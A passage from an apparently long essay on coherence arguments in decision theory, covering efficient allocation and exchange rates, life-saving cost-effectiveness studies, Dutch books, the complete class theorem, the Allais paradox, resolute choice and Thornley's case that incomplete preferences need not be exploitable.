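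An efficient plan P has such a line whenever the possible plans form a convex set, which means that every point on a straight line between two possible plans is also a possible plan. The proof has four steps:

1. Consider all the points that have more of both benefits than P. They fill the area above and to the right of P. No possible plan lies there, because P is efficient.
2. This area and the set of possible plans are both convex and don't overlap. There is therefore a straight line through P with one of them on each side.
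3. The line can't slope upwards, because it would then run into the area above and to the right of P. So its equation is w₁a + w₂b = constant, where neither weight is negative.
4. Every possible plan is on the line or below it, so none has a higher weighted sum than P.

With more than two kinds of benefit, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line. The weighted sum is a utility function, and this time we derived it by assuming only that Robert wants more of each benefit and doesn't pass up a plan that gives more of both. One of the weights may be zero, as at (100, 0), where Robert saves only children.

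### An efficient plan with no exchange rate

Now suppose there are only three possible plans: (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). All three are efficient, because moving from one to another always means losing some of one benefit. But no weights make the middle plan best. Its weighted sum is 4w₁ + 4w₂. The outer plans have sums of 10w₁ and 10w₂, which average 5w₁ + 5w₂. The larger of these sums is at least as high as their average, so one of the outer plans always beats the middle one. Robert can therefore choose (4, 4) without wasting anything, even though no exchange rate between the two benefits would explain his choice.

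If he can split his budget evenly between the two outer plans and get half of each result, he gets (5, 5). That beats (4, 4) on both counts, so the middle plan would no longer be efficient. But if the outer plans are a children's wing and a geriatric wing, half of each may treat nobody. He could also toss a coin between them, which would save five children and five older people on average but always leave one group with nothing. Whether that average is as good as saving five of each for certain is a question about risk. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem uses similar geometry for such questions.

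Yudkowsky suggests that if no set of relative values fits a trader's choices, another strategy would have given the trader more fruit. The three plans show that this can be false when the trader can't divide and combine the options. Yudkowsky does say that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments rather than proofs.

Robert's choice of (4, 4) still fits a different kind of utility function. If he multiplies the two numbers instead of adding them, the middle plan scores 16 and the others score 0. He then has no fixed exchange rate, because what he would give up to save another child depends on how many of each group he is already saving. A single score can therefore describe his choices, but we can't work it out by finding one rate and applying it everywhere.

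### How much did misallocation cost?

Tengs and colleagues (1995), at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, tried to find out how far life-saving measures in the United States were from a common price. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, they gathered published economic analyses of 587 measures that reduce the risk of premature death, adjusted the estimates to make them more comparable, and calculated the net cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2,800,000 for the control of toxins.

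Many of the measures were not in use, so these differences don't show how much money anyone wasted. Tammy Tengs and John Graham therefore did a second study, of 185 measures with national figures, and asked experts how widely people used each one. Tengs summarised the results in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank. The measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first could have saved 1,230,000 years of life. Tengs and Graham put the difference at about 60,000 lives a year.

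In the report Tengs also compares four ways of spending the same $210 million a year on ten of the measures:

| What gets money first | Life-years saved |
|---|---|
| Actual spending | 7,645 |
| Measures that affect the most people | 8,999 |
| Measures that save the most life-years | 8,357 |
| Measures with the lowest total cost | 8,367 |
| Measures with the lowest cost per life-year | 9,325 |

The last row follows Robert's rule. It gains 1,680 more life-years than actual spending does, and about 1,300 of those come from advising all pregnant smokers to stop, instead of 80% of them. This advice saves more money than it costs, so it would be worth funding whatever price is put on a life-year.

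Under the same rule applied to all 185 measures, the $21.4 billion would have gone to everything that cost less than about $600,000 per life-year. Actual spending averaged only about $36,000 per life-year, but that average combined very different prices. The country was paying $5.4 million per life-year to control radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants, while 20% of black newborns were not screened for sickle cell disease, even though screening cost $236 per life-year. Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from the emission controls to the screening would save an additional 192 life-years.

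In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) disputes the figure of 60,000 lives. The Environmental Protection Agency had never implemented 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the second study. Yet Tengs testified that she and Graham had assumed zero use for only 20 of the study's 185 measures, so they must have treated at least 59 of the unimplemented ones as partly in use and reallocated money that may never have been spent. Tengs replied that experts thought the measures might get some use without a rule. Heinzerling finds it implausible that firms would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily.

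Some measures also appeared more than once, with estimates from different analysts, and the emission controls at phosphorus plants appeared five times. Tengs and Graham didn't publish which measures they had counted as in use, so Heinzerling couldn't calculate how much these problems had inflated the total. The problems make the 60,000 unreliable, but they don't affect the gain from advising more pregnant smokers.

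Heinzerling's other objections concern what the studies counted as a benefit. The studies left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems. They counted years of life instead of lives, which gives less weight to older people. They also reduced the value of future years by 5% a year, so the last of 42 extra years counted as about an eighth of a year. A country that cares about rivers or about treating old and young equally may be spending efficiently even if it could save more life-years. But if we can add a new benefit whenever spending looks wasteful, no pattern of spending will ever count as waste, so we have to say what the country values before we look at its budget.

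A more recent study compares what one health service pays for the same benefit from new drugs and from existing services. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new drugs the National Health Service in England should fund. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health or, for example, two years at half that quality. *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 183 drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 cost the service an extra £75.1 billion and produced 3.75 million QALYs. Existing services produce about one QALY for every £15,000, so the same money could have produced 5 million. On these estimates, paying more per QALY for new drugs than for existing services lost patients the equivalent of 1.25 million years in full health.

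This result depends heavily on the £15,000 figure. The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, so there would be almost no loss if existing services also cost that much. Naci and colleagues find a gain if existing services cost £30,000 per QALY. They defend £15,000 as the best available estimate, backed by extensive research, and say that NICE's usual limit of £20,000 to £30,000 had no empirical basis.

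### One rate, but which one?

Suppose two hospitals each have the possible plans in the drawing, with a² + b² ≤ 10,000. One saves 60 children and 80 older people, and the other saves 80 children and 60 older people. Neither hospital wastes anything on its own, and together they save 140 of each group. But if both valued the two groups equally, each hospital would save about 70.7 of each, for a total of about 141.4 of each. By using different exchange rates, the hospitals lose at least one child and one older person whom they could have saved with the same money.

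They could avoid this by agreeing on any rate. If both chose (60, 80), they would save 120 children and 160 older people, and no other pair of plans would save more of one group without saving fewer of the other. Efficiency gives them a reason to use a common rate, but it doesn't determine how many older people a child is worth, either for them or for an administrator who has no settled view.

NICE has to make choices of this kind. In April 2026 its standard limit rose to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, after what NICE describes as a government decision, made partly to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy. For very rare diseases, NICE can accept £100,000 to £300,000. Paying such different prices for a QALY wastes money if only QALYs matter, but it may not if the government also values a drug industry or cares more about patients whose diseases few companies try to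 treat. Naci and colleagues note that surveys have found no public support for giving priority to patients with greater unmet needs.

Some charitable funders choose their exchange rates openly. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that malaria nets prevent the death of one child under five for about $7,000. To compare this with programmes that do other kinds of good, it assigns each kind of benefit a moral weight. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes a similar method at the funder Open Philanthropy. Where possible, its staff convert reductions in early death, illness and poverty into a single unit, and then fund each area until another dollar would do equal good in all of them. To do this, they must first decide how much illness or poverty counts for as much as a death.

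## Bets and coin flips: what avoiding waste implies under uncertainty

A charitable funder that has decided how much illness is as bad as one death may still not know whether a particular grant will work. To compare a likely small benefit with an unlikely large one, it has to weight the value of each possible result. In expected utility theory, the weights are the probabilities of the results. The argument from efficiency therefore succeeds only if an agent that uses any other weights wastes something.

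### A bookmaker who loses whatever happens

Suppose a bookmaker trades two tickets on tomorrow's weather, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She sets a single price for each ticket and will buy or sell any number at that price. If her prices are 60 cents for rain and 70 cents for no rain, a customer can sell her one of each for $1.30. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the customer pays her $1 and keeps 30 cents. If her prices are 40 and 50 cents, the customer can instead buy both tickets for 90 cents and collect $1. Whenever the two prices don't add up to $1, she loses the difference on every pair. Real bookmakers can profit from prices that add up to more than $1 because they only sell at those prices.

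A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The agent finds each bet acceptable, but together they lose however events turn out. The philosopher Frank Ramsey used the idea in 1926 to argue that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. A person whose beliefs broke those rules could have "a book made against him by a cunning better", a phrase quoted in *The Next Swan*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out a similar argument and published a full account in 1937.

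Other Dutch books enforce other rules. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has one for conditional probability, which I have put in terms of a cricket match. The bookmaker now prices three tickets:

- "Rain" costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it rains.
- "Cancelled, if it rains" costs 70 cents and pays $1 if rain stops the match. If it stays dry, she refunds the price.
- "Rain and cancelled" costs 20 cents and pays $1 if both happen.

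By her first two prices, the last ticket should cost 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 cents. A customer sells her ten of each of the dearer tickets and buys ten of the cheap one:

| Tomorrow | "Rain" | "Cancelled, if it rains" | "Rain and cancelled" | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | +$4 |
| Rain, match played | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | +$1 |
| Rain, match cancelled | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | +$1 |

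She is an unusual bookmaker, though, because she trades with anyone, buys and sells at the same price, and values every dollar equally. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody should do business like this, because customers who know more than she does will choose the bets that suit them. In *On expected utility*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) lists other ways someone with inconsistent beliefs might avoid a sure loss. She could refuse to name prices, or might never meet a customer who notices the inconsistency. She might even meet "Czech bookies", whose trades would guarantee her a profit from the same mistake. His main worry is that having her name a fair price for a chance of $1 already assumes that she trades chances for utility at a definite rate, which is close to what the argument is supposed to prove.

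Yudkowsky also has a version without a bookmaker. An agent gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails 0.7. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if a coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if tails, in return for one apple. It values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accepts, so it swaps an apple for four fifths of one. If its weights had added up to 0.9, it would have valued a guaranteed 1.1 apples at 0.99 and refused to give up one apple for them. That second mistake is inefficient even without an adversary. But the example still assumes that the agent multiplies values by some kind of weight.

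Someone can also avoid Dutch books and still have terrible judgement. If the bookmaker charges 1 cent for a bet on rain and 99 cents for a bet on no rain during a monsoon, nobody can be certain of beating her, but she will lose money almost every day.

### Forecasts that change with new evidence

Prices that are consistent at every moment can still lead to a sure loss because of how they change over time. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) study this in programs that update their forecasts on new data. They call such a program coherent if its present forecast equals the average of its possible updated forecasts, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. Applying the rules of probability exactly guarantees this, but doing so takes too much computation for most programs.

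Suppose a program gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow in its morning forecast. In the evening it will read a barometer, and it assigns equal probability to a low and a high reading. It will then change its forecast to 80% if the reading is low and 40% if it is high. These average 60%, not 70%, so the program is incoherent.

If the program accepts any trade at a price it considers fair, the largest share of its wealth that someone can take for certain is

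D / (1 + D)

Here D is the total variation distance between the present forecast and the average future one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. In this case D is 0.1, so the largest sure loss is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If the program starts with $110, it loses $10:

| When | What the program does | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Pays $70 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains | $40 |
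| Morning | Receives $60 for promising to pay, in the evening, $1 per percentage point of its new forecast | $100 |
| Evening | Pays $80 or $40 on the promise, and receives the same amount for selling a ticket worth $100 if it rains | $100 |
| Next day | Receives $100 and pays $100 if it rains, and neither if it doesn't | $100 |

The formula assumes that the program must always have enough cash to cover everything it might owe on what it has sold, without counting what others might owe it. This is why the tickets can't be for more than $100.

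The same assumption explains the general limit. Let L be the share of its wealth that the program loses for certain, and let R be the gap between the best and worst payoffs of its morning bets on rain, also as a share of its wealth. L can't be more than D × R, because the trades are fair apart from the mismatch between the forecasts. R can't be more than 1 − L, because of the cash rule. So L is at most D(1 − L), which means L is at most D/(1 + D). The largest possible D is 1, so the sure loss is at most half the program's wealth.

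We can't tell from the 9% which forecast is more accurate. If it rains after 70% of such mornings, the morning forecast is right and something is wrong with the evening ones. A program that forecast 50% every morning and evening, whatever the barometer showed, would be useless but have a D of 0.

Reason and colleagues found the same separation in real models. They tested two variants of TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, and one or the other was the most accurate model on seven of their eight datasets. On every classification dataset, TabPFN was also at least ten times as incoherent, by their measure, as a nearly coherent but generally less accurate method. So developers who select models for accuracy are not necessarily selecting for coherence.

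An incoherent model can waste resources even when nobody is betting against it. In one experiment, a simplified statistical model chose 100 data points to learn from, one at a time, using two versions of a selection rule that always agree if the model is coherent. The model chose worse data than random selection would have with one version, but did almost as well as an exact calculation with the other. In a larger test with eight approximate models, the two versions disagreed on between 26% and 80% of decisions, depending on the model. But the loss from a disagreement had no correlation with how incoherent the model was, and depended mainly on how accurate it was.

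### The complete class theorem

The bets so far concern the weights, and they mostly rely on the assumption that an agent should use weights at all. Yudkowsky says the real argument for using weights is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, though he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. A small example conveys much of the argument.

A farmer has to sow before he knows whether the summer will be wet or dry. Each crop gives him a certain amount of utility in each case:

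| Crop | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Millet | 0 | 10 |
| Barley | 4 | 4 |

These are the same numbers as in the hospital example with three possible plans, where choosing (4, 4) wasted nothing. Now suppose the farmer can toss a coin and sow rice on heads and millet on tails. His expected utility is then 5 whether the summer is wet or dry. Barley gives him only 4 either way, so sowing barley is a dominated strategy.

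If we give the wet summer a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and the dry summer a weight of 1 − w, rice scores 10w and millet scores 10(1 − w). As in the hospital example, one of the two always beats the middle option. Rice is best if w is at least 0.5, and millet is best if w is at most 0.5. At exactly 0.5, rice, millet and any random mixture of the two all score 5. So each undominated option maximises a weighted sum for some w. Like probabilities, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, although we assumed nothing about how likely rain was.

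If barley gave 6 in both summers, the coin toss would no longer dominate it, and barley would have the highest score for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. A farmer who sowed barley would be acting as if he thought the chance of a wet summer was in that range.

As Carlsmith presents it, the theorem has these conditions:

- There are finitely many possible worlds, observations and actions.
- The agent chooses a policy, which says what to do after each observation, and it may choose at random between policies.
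- The result of each action in each world is already a single number, its utility, and the agent values a random policy in a given world at its average utility there.

Under these conditions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every world a probability above zero. The proof uses the supporting line from the hospital example, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

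The last condition assumes much of what the argument from efficiency is meant to show. The theorem starts from a single number for each harvest, so it can't explain why a farmer who wants food, leisure and his neighbours' respect should have such numbers. It also gives a farmer who dislikes gambling no reason to change his mind. In a wet summer the coin toss gives him either 10 or 0, and he may think this is worse than a certain 4. To call barley dominated, we have to treat an even chance of 10 or 0 as worth 5, which already applies expected utility within each world.

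Carlsmith also points out that the theorem doesn't require an agent with beliefs to maximise expected utility by those beliefs. Suppose the farmer is 99% sure that the summer will be wet and sows millet anyway. He expects 0.1 units instead of 9.9, but no other option does as well in a dry summer, so his strategy isn't dominated. An observer could describe him as maximising expected utility only by pretending that he expected a dry summer.

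With enough possible worlds, hardly anything is dominated. Carlsmith's example, which he owes to Katja Grace, is that stabbing a pencil into your own eye is undominated if there is one possible world in which gods reward this more than anything else you could do. Carlsmith still counts the theorem in favour of expected utility, because in small examples like the farmer's it rules out many policies.

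### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that starts from an agent's preferences between acts, without assuming any probabilities or utilities. An act gives some result in each possible state of the world. If the preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, the agent maximises expected utility, and as Mongin (2018) notes, the preferences determine a unique set of probabilities. Roughly, if you would rather receive a prize if it rains than if the home team wins, you think rain is more likely.

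Savage motivated two of the postulates with the sure-thing principle. If you would prefer one act to another whether you learned that it will rain or that it won't, you should prefer it before you know. Baccelli and Hartmann, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, show that each of these postulates is equivalent to a condition forbidding some kind of dominated choice. But these conditions apply to preferences between acts, so they don't show that an agent who violates them will lose anything. Carlsmith adds that Savage's set-up pairs every result with every state, so it includes an act that gives you a sunny day in the park if it is raining everywhere all day.

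Many people make choices that don't fit any probabilities. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. Yet they would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, because yellow wins in both bets. Gustafsson argues that such preferences are open to a money pump.

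### Two pennies and a coin flip

Most people violate independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom about mixing two lotteries with a third, in a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Yudkowsky uses a simplified version:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

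Each risky option pays nothing if the prize isn't won. Most people choose A in the first case and B in the second. No utility function fits both choices. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1, and $1 million a utility of x. The first choice implies that x is more than 0.9. The second implies that 0.5x is less than 0.45, so x is less than 0.9.

The second choice adds a coin toss to the first. On heads you get nothing, and on tails you get A or B from the first row. Under independence, the toss shouldn't change your preference.

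Yudkowsky shows how this violation can lose you money. In his example, a switch is set to A. Someone will toss a coin, and on tails you will play whichever option the switch shows. Before the toss you face the second choice, where you prefer B, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, you then face the first choice, where you prefer A, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have given you the same option and saved you two pennies. If the coin lands heads, you have lost one penny and gained nothing.

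You can avoid this if you see the second offer coming. You would know you were going to move the switch back, so you would keep your first penny. But a money pump from Gustafsson works even on people who look ahead. This time the switch starts at B, where you want it before the toss, and after tails you will be free to move it to A. Someone offers to lock it at B for a penny. You know you will move it if it isn't locked, so you are choosing between A for nothing and B for a penny. With so much money at stake you prefer B, so you pay, even though you could have had B for nothing by leaving the switch alone.

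Yudkowsky accepts that it can be reasonable to pay for certainty, since you can plan better when you know what you will have. But here the toss is only a minute away, which leaves little time to plan. He also accepts that people may value the feeling of being certain, although he doubts that one minute of it is worth more than a good chance of another $4 million.

### Keeping to the plan

*On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 essay on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argues that a rational agent can reject independence. It compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive that postulate from the others, until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky built a consistent geometry without it.

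According to the essay, the best case for independence is a result that Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy the axiom if it has two properties:

- It carries out the plans it makes.
- At each point, its choice depends only on what can still happen from there.

Before the toss, someone with Allais's preferences plans to play B on tails. If the coin lands tails, heads is no longer possible, and they now prefer A. They have to either abandon the plan or stop choosing based only on what can still happen.

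The philosopher Edward McClennen defended giving up the second in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His "resolute" agent compares whole plans at the start, picks the best one and sticks to it. If the switch is at A, the agent pays a penny to move it to B and leaves it there after tails, so it gets what it paid for. If the switch is at B, the agent doesn't need the lock. It wastes nothing in either case, although it violates independence.

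Lara Buchak, another philosopher, defends preferences like Allais's directly. In *Risk and Rationality* she argues that a rational agent may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. For a gamble between a prize and nothing, this means replacing the probability p of the prize with a number r(p), which is lower for a cautious agent. Suppose r turns a 90% chance into 0.8, a 50% chance into 0.4 and a 45% chance into 0.35, and leaves certainty at 1. If $5 million has a utility of 1 and $1 million has a utility of 0.85, the options score as follows:

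| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.85 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Second choice | 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 | 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 |

The agent chooses A and then B, as most people do. A reader of the LessWrong essay mentions Buchak's comparison with fairness between people. Just as we may prefer a more equal society to one with higher total welfare, an agent may care about how well off its worst-off possible future selves would be. Her formula ranks gambles but doesn't cover what to do once the coin has landed, so an agent that uses it can still pay for the lock unless it is also resolute.

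Gustafsson rejects resolute choice because he finds no satisfactory account of what the agent does after tails. He considers several:

- It leaves the switch at B although it now prefers A. It is then acting against its own preference, and the reason for the plan has gone, because heads can no longer happen.
- It changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it now prefers B. It then escapes the money pump only by giving up the preferences that the money pump was meant to discredit.
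- It makes itself unable to move the switch. This adds an option that wasn't in the original problem, and someone could charge for it, as with the lock.
- It cares about keeping to its plans for their own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because having once made a plan is no reason to follow it.

In a reply to Thornley below the essay, its author says that none of this applies to an agent whose preferences are about whole courses of events. Such an agent never prefers A after tails, so it has no preference to resist or revise. This makes the agent consistent, but someone who shares Gustafsson's view will ask why its preferences after tails should still depend on a result that can no longer happen.

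That question matters less if we want to predict what machines will do. A person who makes a plan can usually still break it, which is one of Gustafsson's reasons for doubting that a plan can bind anyone. A program that can rewrite its own code might delete the part that would reconsider. Developers might also train a program on the results of complete runs, so that it learned a whole policy and never compared the options halfway through. If a system were resolute for either reason, it would not need to satisfy independence to avoid losing the pennies.

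### Objections to the 2026 essay

The essay concludes that we should stop using expected utility theory to describe people, AI systems and possible superintelligences. One of several objections from readers challenges its central argument. Money pumps are bad because they leave the agent with less than it could have had. But an agent that sticks to B when it could have A, and would prefer A, also ends up worse off by its own preferences, so it seems odd to insist on avoiding money pumps while allowing this. A resolute agent can answer that it compares whole plans, and that its plan was the best one before the toss. The two sides then disagree about whether to judge the agent's losses from before or after the toss, and adding up the money lost doesn't settle that.

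Another objection concerns the essay's main example of a resolute agent, which bets to maximise the long-run growth of its wealth. A reader argued that an expected utility maximiser would make the same choices if its utility were the logarithm of its final wealth, so the example doesn't violate independence. The author answered that the two differ when gains add up instead of multiplying, because the growth-maximiser then ignores risk. The reader replied that the two would behave almost identically when the bets were small, and that ignoring risk on large bets could ruin the agent and end its growth. This is a serious problem for the example. Sticking to a plan doesn't distinguish the agent from an ordinary expected utility maximiser, which also sticks to its plans.

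The essay's defence of Allais's preferences also has a problem, which one reader noticed. It says that an agent with a large safety net can take more risk, but people do the opposite in Allais's original version. The first choice there is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is the same, except that an 89% chance of $1 million becomes an 89% chance of nothing in both options. People play safe in the first choice, even though it is the one with the safety net.

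Thornley pointed out that in the Allais case, getting nothing is more disappointing if you have just turned down a certain million. If you care about this, "nothing, with disappointment" is a different outcome from "nothing", and your choices may not violate independence. The author replied that if one could explain away any violation by adding details to the outcomes, the axiom would not rule out any choices. The same difficulty arose earlier with the driver who might prefer "Palo Alto after a lap" to "Palo Alto before a lap".

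A reader suggested testing Thornley's explanation by giving the prizes to a charity and telling the subjects that they will never find out which prize it received. They couldn't then be disappointed by the result, so if they still chose A and then B, disappointment wouldn't explain it. Thornley liked the idea but didn't know of any such study. The reader later added that a small charity might need its first million much more than the next four, so the experimenter would have to choose a cause where five times the money does five times the good.

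The essay also draws support from updateless decision theory, which AI safety researchers developed for agents that choose a single policy covering every observation they might make and don't reconsider it afterwards. It quotes a 2022 comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who wrote that every argument for utility functions he knew of assumes that agents stop caring about a possibility once they observe that it didn't happen. Another reader replied that an updateless agent may still satisfy independence when it chooses its policy. It would then have a utility function over policies rather than over the separate choices within them.

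An agent that violates independence can still have a single score. According to the essay, if its preferences satisfy the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some function gives every lottery a number, with higher numbers for preferred lotteries. But we can no longer calculate that number by averaging the utilities of the outcomes. To predict such an agent's choice after tails, we might need to know what would have happened on heads.

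The essay and Gustafsson both rely on completeness. The essay needs it because an agent that can't compare two lotteries has no score that represents all its preferences. Gustafsson's money pump with the lock only shows that an agent shouldn't prefer A to B and then reverse that preference when a coin toss comes first. An agent that preferred A to B, but was indifferent between them or couldn't compare them when a coin toss came first, would not pay for the lock. To rule out those cases and reach the full axiom, he has to assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

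## A trader who cannot rank some options

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that an agent could violate completeness without wasting anything. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If he is right, efficiency alone would not give such an agent a utility function, and Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence would not work on it either.

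### Gaps and ties

Suppose a trader has no preference between a jewelled egg and her wedding album. We can test whether she is indifferent by adding a dollar to the egg, as with the driver who was offered a dollar to go to San Francisco. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap.

No utility function can describe these preferences. It would have to give the egg and the album the same number, because she prefers neither. It would also have to give the egg plus a dollar the same number as the album, for the same reason. The egg would then have the same number with or without the dollar, although she prefers to have the dollar.

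Gustafsson uses a similar test, with a small loss instead of the extra dollar. He points out that without such a test, completeness would make no practical difference. If we took an agent with a utility function and relabelled all its ties as gaps, it would be no easier to exploit.

### Selling the egg and buying it back

Suppose the trader owns the egg (A). Someone offers her the album (B) in exchange. If she accepts, they will offer to swap the album for A−, which is the egg minus a dollar.

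Neither trade goes against her preferences, because she has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−. But if she makes both trades, she ends up with the egg she started with and one dollar less. She has followed a dominated strategy, even if she knew about both offers from the start.

Unlike the driver with circular preferences, she could have refused either offer without going against her preferences. Thornley suggests a policy of never taking an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, once she has traded A for B, she must refuse A− and keep the album.

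Thornley proves that this policy never makes her choose against her preferences. He assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which trades she will face, and that she can predict her later choices and take them into account. Suppose she can take X now, or wait and choose between Y and Z:

1. She waits only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X.
2. If Y is worse than X, the policy rules it out, so she has to take Z.
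3. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z.
4. But she would then prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and so, by transitivity, X to Z. Both Y and Z would be worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning works for longer series of trades. If she didn't know which trades were coming, she might still lose a dollar, but Thornley would blame her lack of information and not her preferences.

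### The missing theorem

The example of the egg and the album supports Thornley's wider claim that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. He reviews the results that AI safety researchers cite to the contrary. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem concern degrees of belief, so they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent can already rank every outcome.

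A commenter objected to Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem. Yudkowsky uses the term more loosely, for any result of the form "an agent that avoids this kind of self-inflicted loss has that kind of consistency". The commenter thought the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem obviously counted, and found the essay's title misleading. Thornley replied that, whichever loss and kind of consistency we choose, either no such theorem exists or it can't support the conclusion that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. The commenter answered that a term can cover a loose family of results even if some arguments based on them fail. Thornley was willing to give up the term, but the exchange did not produce the theorem he says is missing.

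### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson rejects policies like Thornley's for the same reason he rejects resolute choice. Once the trader has swapped the egg for the album, she can no longer keep the egg for free. He regards that lost option as a sunk cost, which shouldn't affect her choice between the album and A−.

He thinks her mistake is to give up the egg in the first place. By doing so she risks ending up with A−, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the egg. A cautious trader would therefore keep it. But Gustafsson has a longer series of offers that exploits even a cautious trader. She again owns the egg, and accepting any offer ends the series:

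| Offer | What she has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, minus $1 |
| 2 | The egg, minus $2 |
| 3 | The album |
| 4 | The album, minus $1 |

If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg and all her money. She reasons backwards:

- At offer 4, she has a gap between the egg and the album minus $1, so she might choose either.
- At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave her with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album. It couldn't leave her with anything better than the album, so she accepts.
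- At offer 2, she is in effect choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album. She has a gap between these, so she might choose either.
- At offer 1, refusing could therefore leave her with the egg minus $2, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. She pays the dollar.

Thornley's policy would save her this dollar. She couldn't accept offer 2 after refusing offer 1, or offer 4 after refusing offer 3. So if she refuses offer 1, she ends up with either the album or the egg and pays nothing.

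The disagreement is about whether the trader may take into account the options she has already turned down. Gustafsson's sunk-cost objection is a serious point about rationality, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines. A programmer can make a program keep a list of rejected options and check it before each choice, even if doing so is irrational.

Completeness may also require less than it seems to. On Gustafsson's view, an agent has complete preferences if it would arrive at a ranking whenever it compared two options. A rational agent doesn't need to have every ranking stored in its head, just as a calculator can work out any sum we ask for without storing them all.

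### A past choice as a minimum price

The case of Robert, the hospital administrator, shows what Thornley's policy involves when someone makes many choices. Suppose he is sure that saving a child is worth giving up one older person and that it isn't worth giving up more than ten, but he cannot rank the options in between.

He starts with a plan that saves 20 children and 100 older people, and then considers two changes:

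| Plan | Children saved | Older people saved |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 20 | 100 |
| Gives up 5 older people to save 1 child | 21 | 95 |
| Gives up 1 child to save 2 older people | 20 | 97 |

Each change falls within his gap, so he could make either without going against his preferences. But if he makes both, he saves as many children as he originally would have and three fewer older people. That plan is strictly worse than the original, which he turned down, so the policy forbids the second change.

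After the first change, Robert can go back to saving 20 children only if he saves at least five older people in exchange for the child. His earlier choice set that minimum. Before he made it, he could have accepted two.

But this doesn't give him a general exchange rate, because the minimum number of older people he must save in return for giving up a child depends on all his earlier choices. Suppose he finds a way to save a 22nd child by giving up one older person. He could later give up that child to save two older people. He would then be saving 21 children and 96 older people, which is no worse than any plan he has turned down.

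Keeping that record uses resources. Robert can shorten it by deleting any rejected plan that is worse than another on the list, but he has to check every new plan against those that remain. His staff need the record too. If two departments each made one of these changes, neither would have chosen something worse than what it had rejected, but the hospital would save three fewer older people and gain nothing in return. Copies of a computer program that make decisions separately would have the same problem.

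A fixed exchange rate of, say, five older people per child would prevent all these losses, and the staff would only have to remember one number. So even if gaps don't make an agent waste anything directly, the effort of remembering and sharing past choices gives it some reason to close them. That effort is trivial for a hospital that makes a few large decisions a year, but it would be greater for an agent that made millions of small choices in many places at once.

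### Coherence by another route?

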